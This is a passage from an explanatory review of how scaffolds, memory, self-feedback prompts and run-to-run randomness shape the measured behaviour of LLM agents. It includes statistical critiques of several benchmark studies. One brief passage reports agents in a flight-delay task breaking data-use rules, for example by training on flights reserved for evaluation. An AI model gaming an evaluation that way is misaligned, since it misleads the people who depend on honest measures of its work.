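Full history had the opposite effect on agents that operate a phone. *MemGUI-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 128 tasks, most of which require carrying information from one app to another, such as looking up an apartment and recording the commute in a notes app. One of the agents, M3A, normally sends the model a fresh prompt at each step, and a separate memory component supplies needed information from earlier steps. Adding the whole conversation to the prompt raised M3A's success rate from 32.8% to 51.6%.

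They then changed parts of the agents' memory on a sample of 40 tasks. Short-term memory covers the current attempt, and long-term memory lasts across attempts.

| Agent | Change | Success at first attempt | Success within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3A | None | 32.5% | 47.5% |
| M3A | Add full conversation | 52.5% | 70.0% |
| M3A | Remove short-term memory | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| Agent-S2 | None | 27.5% | 45.0% |
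| Agent-S2 | Remove long-term memory | 17.5% | 25.0% |
| Agent-S2 | Remove both | 5.0% | 10.0% |

Removing M3A's short-term memory cut its successes from 13 to one, a drop far too large to attribute to chance. Liu and colleagues conclude that short-term memory is mandatory. The results from their two other agents fit this conclusion less well. Without its record of past actions and thoughts, GUI-Owl-7B kept the same first-attempt score (7.5%), and UI-TARS-1.5-7B fell from 5.0% to 2.5%. Both scored so low with memory that removing it could hardly make them worse.

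Liu and colleagues' headline figure for the benefit of long-term memory is 21.9 points, the difference between Agent-S2's success rate on the first attempt (27.3%) and within three attempts (49.2%) on the full set of tasks. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because any agent that sometimes succeeds will do better with three tries than with one. T3A, which has no long-term memory, gained 19.5 points in the same way. The 40-task ablation is better evidence. Two extra attempts added 17.5 points with long-term memory and 7.5 points without it, but the 10-point difference is only four tasks. A model graded the runs, and when Liu and colleagues checked it against human experts on their own benchmark, about one in six of the runs it marked as successes had failed.

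Which memory design looks best also depends on whether the budget limits steps or tokens. Under a step limit, Agent-S2 beat M3A within three attempts (49.2% to 47.7%). Under a token limit, M3A fell to 21.9%, and Agent-S2 fell further, to 0.0%, because it uses about three times as many tokens per step.

The phone and social results on full history may both be correct. A phone task often depends on an exact price or address from a few screens ago, which a summary can easily omit. In the chain of social situations, nearly all the old text was irrelevant to the current situation. The models also differed, since M3A ran on the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither experiment supports a general rule about how much history to keep.

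A card game made it easier to test the different contents of a memory store separately. In *AgenticSTS*, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro play Slay the Spire 2, in which a game involves hundreds of decisions. Their scaffold builds every prompt from scratch, without a transcript of earlier decisions, out of five parts: standing instructions, the legal moves, the rules of the game, summaries of earlier games and strategic advice. Researchers can switch off one part without rewriting the others. In the main comparison, the team also froze the stores, so nothing an agent did could change what agents retrieved in later games. They counted ten games per condition, all at the lowest difficulty.

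| Condition | Strategic advice | Summaries of earlier games | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced prompt | None | No | 3 of 10 |
| Full prompt | None | No | 4 of 10 |
| Full prompt | Written by people | No | 6 of 10 |
| Full prompt | Filled in from templates | No | 6 of 10 |
| Full prompt | Written by people | Yes | 6 of 10 |

Cheng and colleagues highlight the difference between three wins and six, though they say it is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.37). Those conditions also differ in their prompts. Comparing the full prompt with and without human-written advice isolates the advice better, and the result is four wins against six. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about two times in three (p ≈ 0.66). If the true win rates were 40% and 60%, a study would need roughly 100 games per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ten games are also too few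 to conclude that the summaries of earlier games had no effect.

The same stored material may also help one model and hinder another. Cheng and colleagues gave two other models the summaries and advice developed from Gemini's games, and ran five games per condition. Qwen 3.6 27B's average score rose from 14.6 to 26.9 (a win counts as 100), while DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 41.3 to 33.8. Neither model won a game, and the prompts changed along with the stores, so this is only weak evidence that a memory store suits the model that produced it.

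Cheng and colleagues ran two publicly available agents that keep one growing transcript, and both lost all five of their games. One agent's prompt grew from about 9,000 tokens to as many as 500,000 over a game. The losses can't be attributed to the transcript, because the two agents also used a slightly different version of the game and made a model call for every action, and one of them often attempted invalid moves. Cheng and colleagues did not run their own scaffold with a full history.

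### Copying earlier choices

A memory store can preserve mistakes as well as facts, and Du argues that one bad entry can affect an agent for many steps because the agent acts on it and then records the results. The mechanism is plausible, but Du gives no measurement of the effect. Wu and colleagues saw a related failure in which the memory agent occasionally passed on a speculative inference with too much confidence.

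An entry doesn't have to be false to distort behaviour. A list of an agent's past choices can also lead it to make the same choice again. Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MINI-PSYCH-AGENT*, found signs of this when they put agents through 25 psychological tasks, including card gambling and memory tests. They used three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash, with five memory configurations:

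- Stateless: no record of earlier steps
- Cumulative: the full history
- Window: the last six records
- Retrieval: the six records most similar to the current situation, by word counts
- Surprise: summaries of completed events, plus the current event in full

Memory generally improved performance, raising the share of optimal choices by an average of 7.5 points across the 17 tasks that have a correct or optimal choice. The best configuration depended on the task. In N-back, a test of whether the current item matches the one n places earlier, Window beat Retrieval by 3.3 points, scoring higher in all 15 pairs of runs. Both supply up to six records, so the difference came from which records they selected. Retrieval selects by similarity, which is a poor guide when the task depends on order. In a task about learning risks from experience, Cumulative beat Window by 10.9 points, also scoring higher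 in all 15 pairs.

Cao and colleagues also tested whether the agents behaved like people. For each task, they trained a small neural network on human data to predict the next choice, then averaged the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the agent's choices. A score of −0.637 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.637), or 53%. Scores closer to zero mean that the network predicted the agent's choices better.

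With memory, the scores improved for all three models. But an agent can improve its score without becoming more like a person, because the expected score splits into two parts:

score = −H − D.

H is the entropy of the agent's choices, which measures how random they are. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent's choice probabilities are from the network's. Changing from Stateless to Cumulative raised DeepSeek's score by 0.228, of which 0.174 came from less random choices and 0.054 from a smaller divergence. In N-back, an agent that always answers "non-match" would score −0.249, better than real people's −0.458, without learning anything about the task.

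In whole runs of Castle two-step, a planning task, GPT-5.6 Luna with Cumulative memory chose the same first door as in the previous round 95.8% of the time. The network trained on human choices did so 49.5% of the time when it played on its own. Cao and colleagues conclude that memory brought some behaviour closer to the human range but also made agents more likely than people to repeat themselves.

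### Replayed and live interaction

Researchers can test memory in replay or in live interaction. In replay, the agent receives a recorded history and proposes the next action, but the scaffold ignores the proposal and continues with the recorded action. In live interaction, the scaffold carries out the agent's own action. Replay gives every memory design the same history, which makes differences in results easier to attribute to the design, but it can hide how memory changes the agent's behaviour.

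In an extreme case, an agent always copies the last choice in its memory. When it runs live, its memory contains its own choices, so it never switches between options. In a replay, its memory contains a recorded person's choices. If that person switches between two options half the time, the agent's proposals follow the person's choices one step late, so the agent also appears to switch half the time. The replay gives the agent a more varied history than it would produce itself. A replayed agent also never has to recover from its own mistakes.

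Cao and colleagues compared the two methods on four tasks, with two models, four memory configurations and five random seeds, for 160 matched pairs of runs. The replayed histories came from the networks trained on human data. The agents disagreed with the imposed action 43% to 53% of the time, depending on the configuration, so their memory contained about as many choices they would not have made at that point as choices they would have. In Castle two-step, the second-stage options differed between the replayed and live runs in 66.6% of rounds.

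The best-scoring configuration differed between replay and live interaction in four of the eight combinations of task and model. The table also gives each winner's lead over the runner-up, calculated from the published scores.

| Task and model | Best in replay (lead) | Best live (lead) |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa gambling, DeepSeek | Window (0.002) | Retrieval (0.005) |
| Iowa gambling, Qwen | Window (0.166) | Cumulative (0.005) |
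| Weather, DeepSeek | Retrieval (0.001) | Cumulative (0.113) |
| Weather, Qwen | Window (0.008) | Cumulative (0.124) |
| Castle two-step, DeepSeek | Cumulative (0.003) | Cumulative (0.174) |
| Castle two-step, Qwen | Cumulative (0.044) | Cumulative (0.296) |
| Social bandit, DeepSeek | Window (0.023) | Window (0.003) |
| Social bandit, Qwen | Cumulative (0.009) | Cumulative (0.039) |

The winner changed in four of the eight cases, but in each of those four at least one of the two leads is below 0.01, which Cao and colleagues treat as a near-tie elsewhere in the paper. With five seeds per configuration, a lead that small could easily reverse in a repeat, so these changes are weak evidence that replay picks the wrong memory. The average benefit of memory was also larger in replay (0.389) than live (0.265), but the confidence interval for the difference includes zero (−0.117 to 0.519).

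The size of memory's effect is more informative than which memory design won, and it differed between replay and live runs. For DeepSeek on the Iowa gambling task, Cumulative memory changed the replay score by only −0.003 but raised the live score by 0.249. In Castle two-step, replay instead overstated the benefit of memory for both models. On the weather task, where the agent predicts the weather from a set of cues, Window memory raised DeepSeek's score by 0.045 in replay but lowered it by 0.127 live. The weather replays used histories from an earlier version of the human-trained network, which could explain part of that reversal, but the other two tasks don't have this problem.

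## How do self-feedback prompts change what an agent does?

Many scaffolds tell the agent to plan, reflect or look for mistakes, then include its reply in a later prompt. These instructions are called self-feedback prompts. They can help an agent catch an error, but they can also make it abandon a correct answer, or steer an agent with no task towards a particular subject. Their effect depends a lot on whether the agent receives any new information along with its own words.

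### Where new information comes from

Suppose an agent adds up a column of expenses and reports a total of 4,310 when the correct total is 4,130. A scaffold could feed this total back to the agent in four ways.

| Arrangement | What the next prompt adds | New information about the total |
|---|---|---|
| Output becomes input | The sentence "the total is 4,310" | None |
| Critique and revision | An instruction to check the answer, then the agent's own critique | None |
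| Separate rater, played by the same model | A score from a second call with a different role | None, unless the rater has a file or tool that the first call lacked |
| Reflection after an outside signal | An accounting program's error message, then the agent's explanation of it | At least that 4,310 is wrong |

Some agents built for GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, use a rater in this way alongside a planner and an actor.

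Information theory makes the "None" entries precise. Let X be the first prompt, Y the answer, C the critique and T the correct total. If a fixed model produces Y and C from X alone, then

I(T; Y, C) ≤ I(T; X),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Self-criticism therefore can't recover an expense that is missing from the prompt. It can still help when the whole column is there, because the second attempt at adding may go better than the first. For some problems, checking an answer is also much easier than finding one.

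### The dispute over self-correction

In 2023, Shinn and colleagues introduced Reflexion, a method in which an agent writes a reflection after a failed attempt and keeps it in memory for the next one. They reported gains, but an outside signal such as a failed test could prompt the reflection, so the agent did not have to notice its failure unaided. Later that year, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang and colleagues found that models frequently failed to improve their reasoning without outside feedback. Some of the gains reported for self-correction had depended on access to the correct answers.

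A little arithmetic shows why that access matters. Let a be the share of answers that are correct at first, r the chance that revision repairs a wrong answer, and s the chance that it spoils a correct one. The accuracy after revision is

a′ = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)r.

Suppose a model starts at 60% accuracy, then reviews its answers, correcting a quarter of the wrong ones and changing a fifth of the correct ones to wrong ones. Its accuracy falls to 58%. If the scaffold instead uses an answer key to prompt for revisions only when an answer is wrong, the model keeps all its correct answers and its accuracy rises to 70%. The model is no better at finding its mistakes in the second case, because the answer key identifies them.

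Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five newer models at temperature zero on six benchmarks, without an answer key, tools or human feedback. One benchmark consisted of SAT problems, in which the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Another was the text-only multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions. The table gives accuracy before and after revision, along with the share of initially correct answers that revision made wrong, calculated from the published percentages.

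| Model | SAT accuracy | Correct SAT answers spoiled | HLE accuracy | Correct HLE answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2512 | 34.6% → 65.0% | 6% | 9.5% → 12.5% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 0% | 11.0% → 13.5% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 1% | 13.5% → 20.0% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 1% | 16.5% → 23.5% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro (3 Pro Preview for SAT, 2.5 Pro for HLE) | 97.0% → 100% | 0% | 34.2% → 35.4% | 27% |

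The SAT result is strong evidence that models can correct themselves without outside feedback when the answer is easy to check. On average, revision removed about two-thirds of the errors and spoiled very few correct answers.

HLE accuracy also rose for every model, but this is much weaker evidence of self-correction. Haiku changed more than three-quarters of its correct answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy rose only because it had so many wrong answers to replace. Random guessing on five-option questions would score about 20%, so swapping answers at random could also raise a score of 11%. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with other uses of the extra model calls, such as sampling several answers, so some of the gains may come from the additional computation rather than the critique.

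Pooled across models, revision significantly improved scores on every benchmark, though not for every model. Mistral and Haiku did slightly worse after revising on the multiple-choice half of BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate how easy it is to verify the answers in each BBEH sub-task. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the average gain from revision.

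Revision can also become automatic. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. When prompted to reconsider, Haiku changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. The other four models improved. Stav and colleagues suggest treating such a high revision rate as a sign that the prompt or the task needs adjusting.

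Stronger models seem to gain less from an added critique. Gemini Pro improved by less than two points on both halves of BBEH and on HLE. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of self-correction methods, found that self-correction took a lot of time and brought limited gains for reasoning models, which already work through a problem at length before answering. Models can also correct some errors without a second prompt. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in models' chains of reasoning and found that even models without special reasoning training could recover within the same answer.

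So models can sometimes correct themselves, but adding a critique step to a scaffold can also do harm. Stav and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which revision seemed likely to help, and they left out long-form writing and code. They used GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 only as judges, so their study doesn't show how large the effect is for the strongest models.

### Do an agent's thoughts guide its actions?

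The ReAct loop is a milder form of self-feedback, because every thought the agent writes stays in the prompt. Yao and colleagues credited these thoughts with improving the agent's decisions. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* tested this claim in AlfWorld, a text game about household chores such as heating food or putting an object in a cupboard. A ReAct prompt for this game begins with two worked examples of the kind of chore the agent must do. The researchers changed only these examples.

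| Change to the worked examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 44.7% | 23.3% | 56.6% |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6% | 61.9% | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Thoughts replaced with a generic phrase | 30.0% | 41.0% | 36.6% | 30.0% |
| Objects and places renamed with synonyms | 1.6% | 47.6% | 13.3% | 50.0% |
| One example shows a different chore | 28.3% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 60.0% |
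| Both examples show a different chore | 1.6% | 5.2% | 0.0% | 6.6% |

The three GPT models did better when the thoughts came all at once, and about as well or better when an empty phrase like "take a deep breath" replaced the useful advice. Performance collapsed for all four models when neither example matched the task. The researchers concluded that the models succeeded because the examples resembled the task, and that they were largely imitating those examples.

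The researchers also tried examples of heating an object on tasks that required only picking up an object and putting it somewhere. The heating examples included both of those actions, but GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate still fell from 18% to 0%, so the drop can't be explained by an example of a different chore leaving out an action the agent needs.

The evidence that the content of thoughts hardly matters is weaker. Claude 3 Opus, the best of the four models with the original prompt, fell from 34 successes in 60 tasks to 18 when the generic phrase replaced the thoughts. If the two sets of runs were independent, a difference that large would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand. In addition, the edits changed the thoughts in the examples, but the agent still wrote its own during the task, so the experiment can't show that the agent's own thoughts had no influence.

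*Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), a peer-reviewed version by the same researchers, adds a simulated online shop and more models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-8B. It confirms their main conclusions, again attributing performance mainly to the similarity of the examples. This extends the finding to a second environment, but it is not an independent replication.

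Work by other teams suggests that thoughts written during a run do affect what the agent does next. *ReflAct* (2025) stopped a Llama-3.1-8B agent partway through an AlfWorld task and inserted different thoughts before its next action. With no thought, the agent gave heating the object a high probability and kept some probability for other actions. Thoughts containing wrong or conflicting information made inappropriate actions more likely. This demonstration covers a single situation, but *ReflAct* also measured the entropy of the agent's action probabilities across 134 tasks. The entropy averaged 1.23 without thoughts and 0.30 with them, so thoughts made the agent more decisive, whether or not they were correct. If the logarithms are natural, this is like going from an even choice among 3.4 actions to one among 1.35.

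The developer MiniMax tested whether it matters if the scaffold deletes the model's earlier reasoning before each new call. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning consistently improved results across agent benchmarks, especially in software engineering and in searches that take many steps. MiniMax was evaluating its own model, but its finding agrees with that of *ReflAct*. Both findings are compatible with the 2024 study if the similarity of the examples determines whether an agent can find a way to do a chore, while its own thoughts narrow down the next action.

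### How wording supplies the subject

When an agent has no task, a self-feedback prompt may be the most specific instruction it receives. For example, an agent might have just read two files in an otherwise empty folder. The replies below are invented to illustrate this case.

| Prompt after the first step | A plausible reply, which enters the next prompt | How an observer might describe the run later |
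|---|---|---|
| "Plan your next step." | "I will sort the entries and write an index." | The agent started a project |
| "Reflect on your experience." | "I notice that I was drawn to the second file." | The agent examined its own nature |
| "Note any errors." | "I did not check whether the files were complete." | The agent audited its own work |

The agent has done the same thing in each row, but after one reply its context describes a project, an inner life or a fault, depending on what it was asked. Each self-feedback prompt also makes an assumption. Asking the agent to note errors implies that there are some, which could lead it to make needless changes, as Haiku did in Codenames. Szeider's template asked for both reflection and planning, so it could have encouraged the philosophical runs as well as the productive ones.

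*On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence for this mechanism. It found that repeated rounds of self-correction settle into a stable state, and it attributes this to concepts that the instruction activates in the model, which reduce the model's uncertainty from round to round. If this is right, a repeated instruction partly determines where the process ends up. The experiments gave models tasks, so applying the finding to agents without a task is an inference.

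A model's statements about its own nature are particularly easy to shift. In the system card released with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, Anthropic reports that simple differences in prompting changed what Claude said about itself. By default it expressed uncertainty, but under some prompts it claimed to be a person whose moral status was being denied, and under others it largely dismissed the idea that it could have any welfare.

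### Two copies of Claude in conversation

In a well-known experiment described in the same system card, Anthropic connected two instances of Claude Opus 4 so that each one's message became the other's next input. The instances had no task. They started from minimal prompts, such as "You have complete freedom", and received no further input from users, tools or test results.

In 90–100% of the conversations, the two instances soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then expressed elaborate gratitude, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or empty messages standing for silence. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, about 96 times on average. Anthropic named this end state the "spiritual bliss" attractor and reports that it emerged without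 intentional training.

Jake Eaton, the interviewer in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, described the instances as converging in a kind of feedback loop. Such a loop can make a slight tendency extreme. If each message were 10% more effusive than the last, the conversation would be about twice as effusive after seven turns and 17 times as effusive after 30. These figures are hypothetical, since Anthropic did not measure the change from turn to turn.

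The number of turns affected how the conversations ended. When Anthropic let the instances end the conversation at any point, they stopped after about seven turns on average. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically finished before the spiritual stage. An experimenter who had included a stop option from the start might never have reported an attractor.

The model also reached this state in conversations that did not start empty. In automated safety tests that gave it a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, about 13% of interactions reached the state within 50 turns.

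For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns with each of several models, using the same set-up for all of them. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of those of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The spiritual ending appeared in 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations and in none with models from the 4.5 generation onwards. Opus 4.6 instead ended in exchanges of single emoji 57% of the time. Chance can't account for gaps this wide across 200 conversations per model, so this is much better evidence of differences between models than three runs each could give. Anthropic worded the opening instruction in several ways but pooled the results, so the effect of the wording is unknown.

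The fixed length also affected the newest model, Mythos Preview. In 55% of its conversations, the two instances ended up repeatedly discussing their inability to end the conversation. They really couldn't end it, because the scaffold kept prompting them for another message until turn 30.

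## Why can two nearly identical experiments report different patterns?

When Kozachek and Srivastava repeated one of their task-free conditions, Llama's results changed by more than chance could easily explain, although nobody had changed the set-up on purpose. Many things outside a researcher's control can alter a single step of a run, and the scaffold then passes the result on to later steps.

### What can differ between two runs

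Sampling is the most obvious source of variation. In the licence example, it determined which file the agent tried first. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) points out that a different token may change only the phrasing of a chatbot's answer, but could make a customer-support agent pass a case to a person instead of looking up the order.

At temperature zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token, yet the output can still vary. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server usually processes several users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argues that this is the main cause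 of the variation, because the number of other users keeps changing. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one scores higher, and the model then continues from a different token.

In a test from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 repeats of one prompt at temperature zero gave 80 different completions. With calculations that do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 were identical. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) therefore calls exact repetition a tractable engineering problem. The deterministic version was slower, taking 42 seconds in a separate timing test for work that normally took 26. Exact repetition is tractable for someone who runs the model on their own machines, but most agent researchers rent access to a model, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out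 that users often can't control the hardware. Rounding may also matter above temperature zero, because it shifts the probabilities from which the software samples, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes.

Companies also change their systems without telling users at the time. Between August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's responses worse, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced users' spring 2026 complaints about Claude Code to three changes in the software around the model. One of them, on March 4, lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*.

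Another change was supposed to clear Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the scaffold kept clearing it on every later turn. Anthropic said this made Claude seem "forgetful and repetitive" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A researcher who studied Claude Code in those weeks could easily have reported forgetfulness as a trait of the model, although the weights had not changed. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the three changes affected different parts of the traffic on different schedules, so two teams could have seen different behaviour in the same week.

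If a provider withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can exactly repeat experiments that used it. Kozachek and Srivastava had to replace Claude Sonnet 4 with its successor for this reason. Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem only for teams that run their own copy. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) used such models through hosted services, and they have no record of which build each service was running.

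The agent's surroundings change too. A web page may have new content, and a package installer may fetch newer versions unless the project has a lockfile that fixes them. Even a folder name can matter. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes a test of which cloud provider agents would choose by default. The test ran under the username "azureuser", so every file path contained the name of Microsoft's own cloud service, Azure. The agent chose Azure, and the testers could not tell whether it would have done so anyway. In another test, one model wrote its program in Python on Linux and in .NET on Windows. Microsoft published no data with these examples, so they are useful mainly as a list of things to check.

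If runs have a time limit, the agent completes fewer cycles when the server is slow, which effectively changes the experiment. If a run lasts an hour and each cycle takes 30 seconds, the agent gets 120 cycles. On a busy day, when each cycle takes 45 seconds, it gets 80. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka largely avoided this problem by limiting the computing time of the agent's Python code, which excludes time spent waiting for the model. Parsing errors also use up cycles, and in a bad case, such as Gemma's in the nearly empty sandbox, they can hide the model's behaviour almost completely.

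Finally, two teams with identical transcripts can still report different results because they classify the runs differently. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored each program by the chance that it ranks a delayed flight above a punctual one. In ten of 312 runs, the final program broke the rules on using data, for instance by training on the flights reserved for evaluation. Excluding these runs lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but barely changed the gap between the highest and lowest average (0.0098 against 0.0095).

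### How small errors accumulate

Suppose a task takes 100 steps and the agent must get every one right. If it succeeds at each step with probability 99%, it completes the task with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

If an agent must complete 100 steps without an error, lowering its success rate per step from 99% to 98% reduces its chance of finishing the task from 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% to 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13%. For an 80% chance of detecting the per-step difference, a researcher would need to test about 2,300 single steps at each rate. Detecting the difference in final success would take about 50 complete runs at each rate.

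This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent can't recover from any of them. Real agents often do recover. If the agent in the first example noticed and repaired half of its errors, its success rate would be 61% instead of 37%. A scaffold that returns clear error messages could make that much difference without improving the model's first attempt at any step. But one mistake can also make the next more likely, for example when the agent saves a wrong file name and keeps using it.

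### How early choices steer a run

Two runs can also diverge even if neither agent makes a mistake at first. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. It repeated each combination ten times at each of two temperature settings, for 60,000 runs.

One of the problems asked for a small addition to Django, a toolkit for building websites. In two runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens before the text diverged. In one run, it planned to search for a particular class (a unit of code), and the agent searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the other, it planned to check the Django source code, and the agent searched the whole folder, looked at the code more carefully and succeeded. The two runs show how a small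 difference in wording can lead to a different search, and so to different information in the next prompt, but they can't prove that the wording caused the failure, since later steps also varied.

Setting the temperature to zero delayed the point where runs diverged but did not prevent divergence. In one scaffold, the median position of the first differing token moved from 5 to 56 for DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding, but its success rate fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. A researcher who sets the temperature to zero to make runs repeatable may be measuring a noticeably weaker agent.

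A memory store can make an agent's early choice persist. The following toy model shows how strong this effect can be even when the agent has no preference.

In a toy model, an agent's memory store starts with one note labelled "project" and one labelled "philosophy". In each cycle, the agent draws a note at random, writes a new note with the same label and puts both notes in the store.

In the first cycle, the two labels are equally likely. If the agent draws "project", the store then holds two project notes and one philosophy note, so the chance of another project note is 2/3. After a second project note it is 3/4. Consider any particular sequence of ten cycles with k project notes and 10 − k philosophy notes. Its probability is

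k! (10 − k)! / 11!,

because the number of notes with the drawn label grows by one each time that label comes up, and the total grows from 2 to 11. There are 10! / (k! (10 − k)!) such sequences. Multiplying the two gives 10!/11! = 1/11 for every k from 0 to 10, so a run with ten project notes is exactly as likely as a run with five of each.

All ten new notes therefore agree in 2 of 11 experiments, or 18%. If the toy agent tossed a fair coin in each cycle instead, they would agree in 2 of 1,024, or 0.2%. A fresh run is as likely to start with a project as with philosophy, but someone who saw ten philosophical notes in a row in one run would probably conclude that the agent had a strong interest in philosophy.

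Treating the ten notes as ten separate observations is a mistake. In the toy model, the number of project notes has a variance of 10, compared with 2.5 for the number of heads in ten coin tosses. Ten notes from one run therefore give only as much information about how often the agent writes project notes in general as 2.5 independent notes would. Getting a better estimate requires more runs rather than longer ones, because each run tends to settle at its own mixture.

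The toy model has no task, no new information and no language model with leanings of its own. A strong leaning towards philosophy would make separate runs agree, which the toy model can't produce. Real scaffolds also rarely pick notes at random, and some, like Szeider's, warn the agent when it repeats itself, which should weaken the effect. If the store started with ten notes of each kind, all ten new notes would agree in only about 0.9% of experiments. The toy model shows that feedback alone can produce a consistent-looking run, but not how often this happens in practice.

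*SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents operate business software, attributes the variation between its runs to path dependence of this general kind. On one task, Claude Opus and Qwen had the same best score of 0.80, but Qwen could not reach it reliably. Another model, Doubao, scored 0.10 in all three runs. Three runs are few, and the benchmark did not isolate the cause, but the example shows why a best score is a poor predictor of the next attempt.

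### How much results vary in practice

Bjarnason and colleagues ran each configuration ten times on a large benchmark. The gap between the best and worst scores for a single configuration ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The typical standard deviation was 1.5 points, and setting the temperature to zero did not reduce it. A two-point improvement reported from one run of each agent could therefore easily be noise.

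The number of runs needed to detect a difference d between two agents, when the standard deviation between runs is s, is roughly

n = 16 s² / d²

for each agent, with an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level. At s = 1.5 points, a two-point difference requires 9 runs of the benchmark per agent, and a one-point difference requires 36. Both scaffolds in this experiment kept the full history, so the results don't show how much variation summaries or other memory stores might add.

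On a single task, runs of the same system can vary more than the systems differ from each other. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six systems (three scaffolds with two models) 52 times each on the flight-delay task. Among the runs that kept to the rules, the systems' averages spanned 0.0095, while the typical standard deviation within one system was 0.0107. When they compared two scaffolds on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker scaffold came out ahead in 28% to 44% of the possible comparisons. By the formula above, they would have needed 39 to 113 runs of each scaffold to detect the largest scaffold differences they saw on the two GLM models they compared.

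They also moved the three scaffolds to a larger model and found a clear average improvement of 0.0091. Even so, comparing a single run of each model would have favoured the smaller one 28% of the time. The two sets of runs took place on consecutive days, so a change at the hosting service could in principle explain the improvement. They checked this by comparing the first and second halves of the larger model's runs, whose averages agreed to four decimal places. An earlier, smaller comparison, in which the two models' runs overlapped in time, had found a similar improvement. Neither check rules out a change between the two days, but together they make it unlikely.

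Running each task more times does not make up for having too few tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents on 89 command-line tasks, with at least five attempts at each. An informal statistical reanalysis of its public leaderboard compared agents ranked next to each other and found no significant difference in 24 of 25 pairs. Among all 325 pairs of agents, 23% showed no significant difference, which doesn't prove that the agents in those pairs are equally good.

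The problem lay mostly in the number of tasks, because attempts at the same task tended to have the same outcome. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation that lies between tasks, was 0.5 to 0.8. With m attempts per task and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average score is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

times what it would be if all attempts were independent. For five attempts and ρ = 0.75, this factor is 4, so the confidence interval should be twice as wide. The reanalysis found about the same thing: treating all 52,104 attempts as independent made the intervals half as wide as they should have been. An agent that solves an easy task five times has not shown that it can solve five tasks.

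### Measuring consistency

An average score doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, proposed separate measures for this. For a task on which the agent succeeds in a share p of its runs, they define outcome consistency as

(2p − 1)²,

and then average over tasks. The value is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. With five runs, an agent that succeeds four times gets 0.36.

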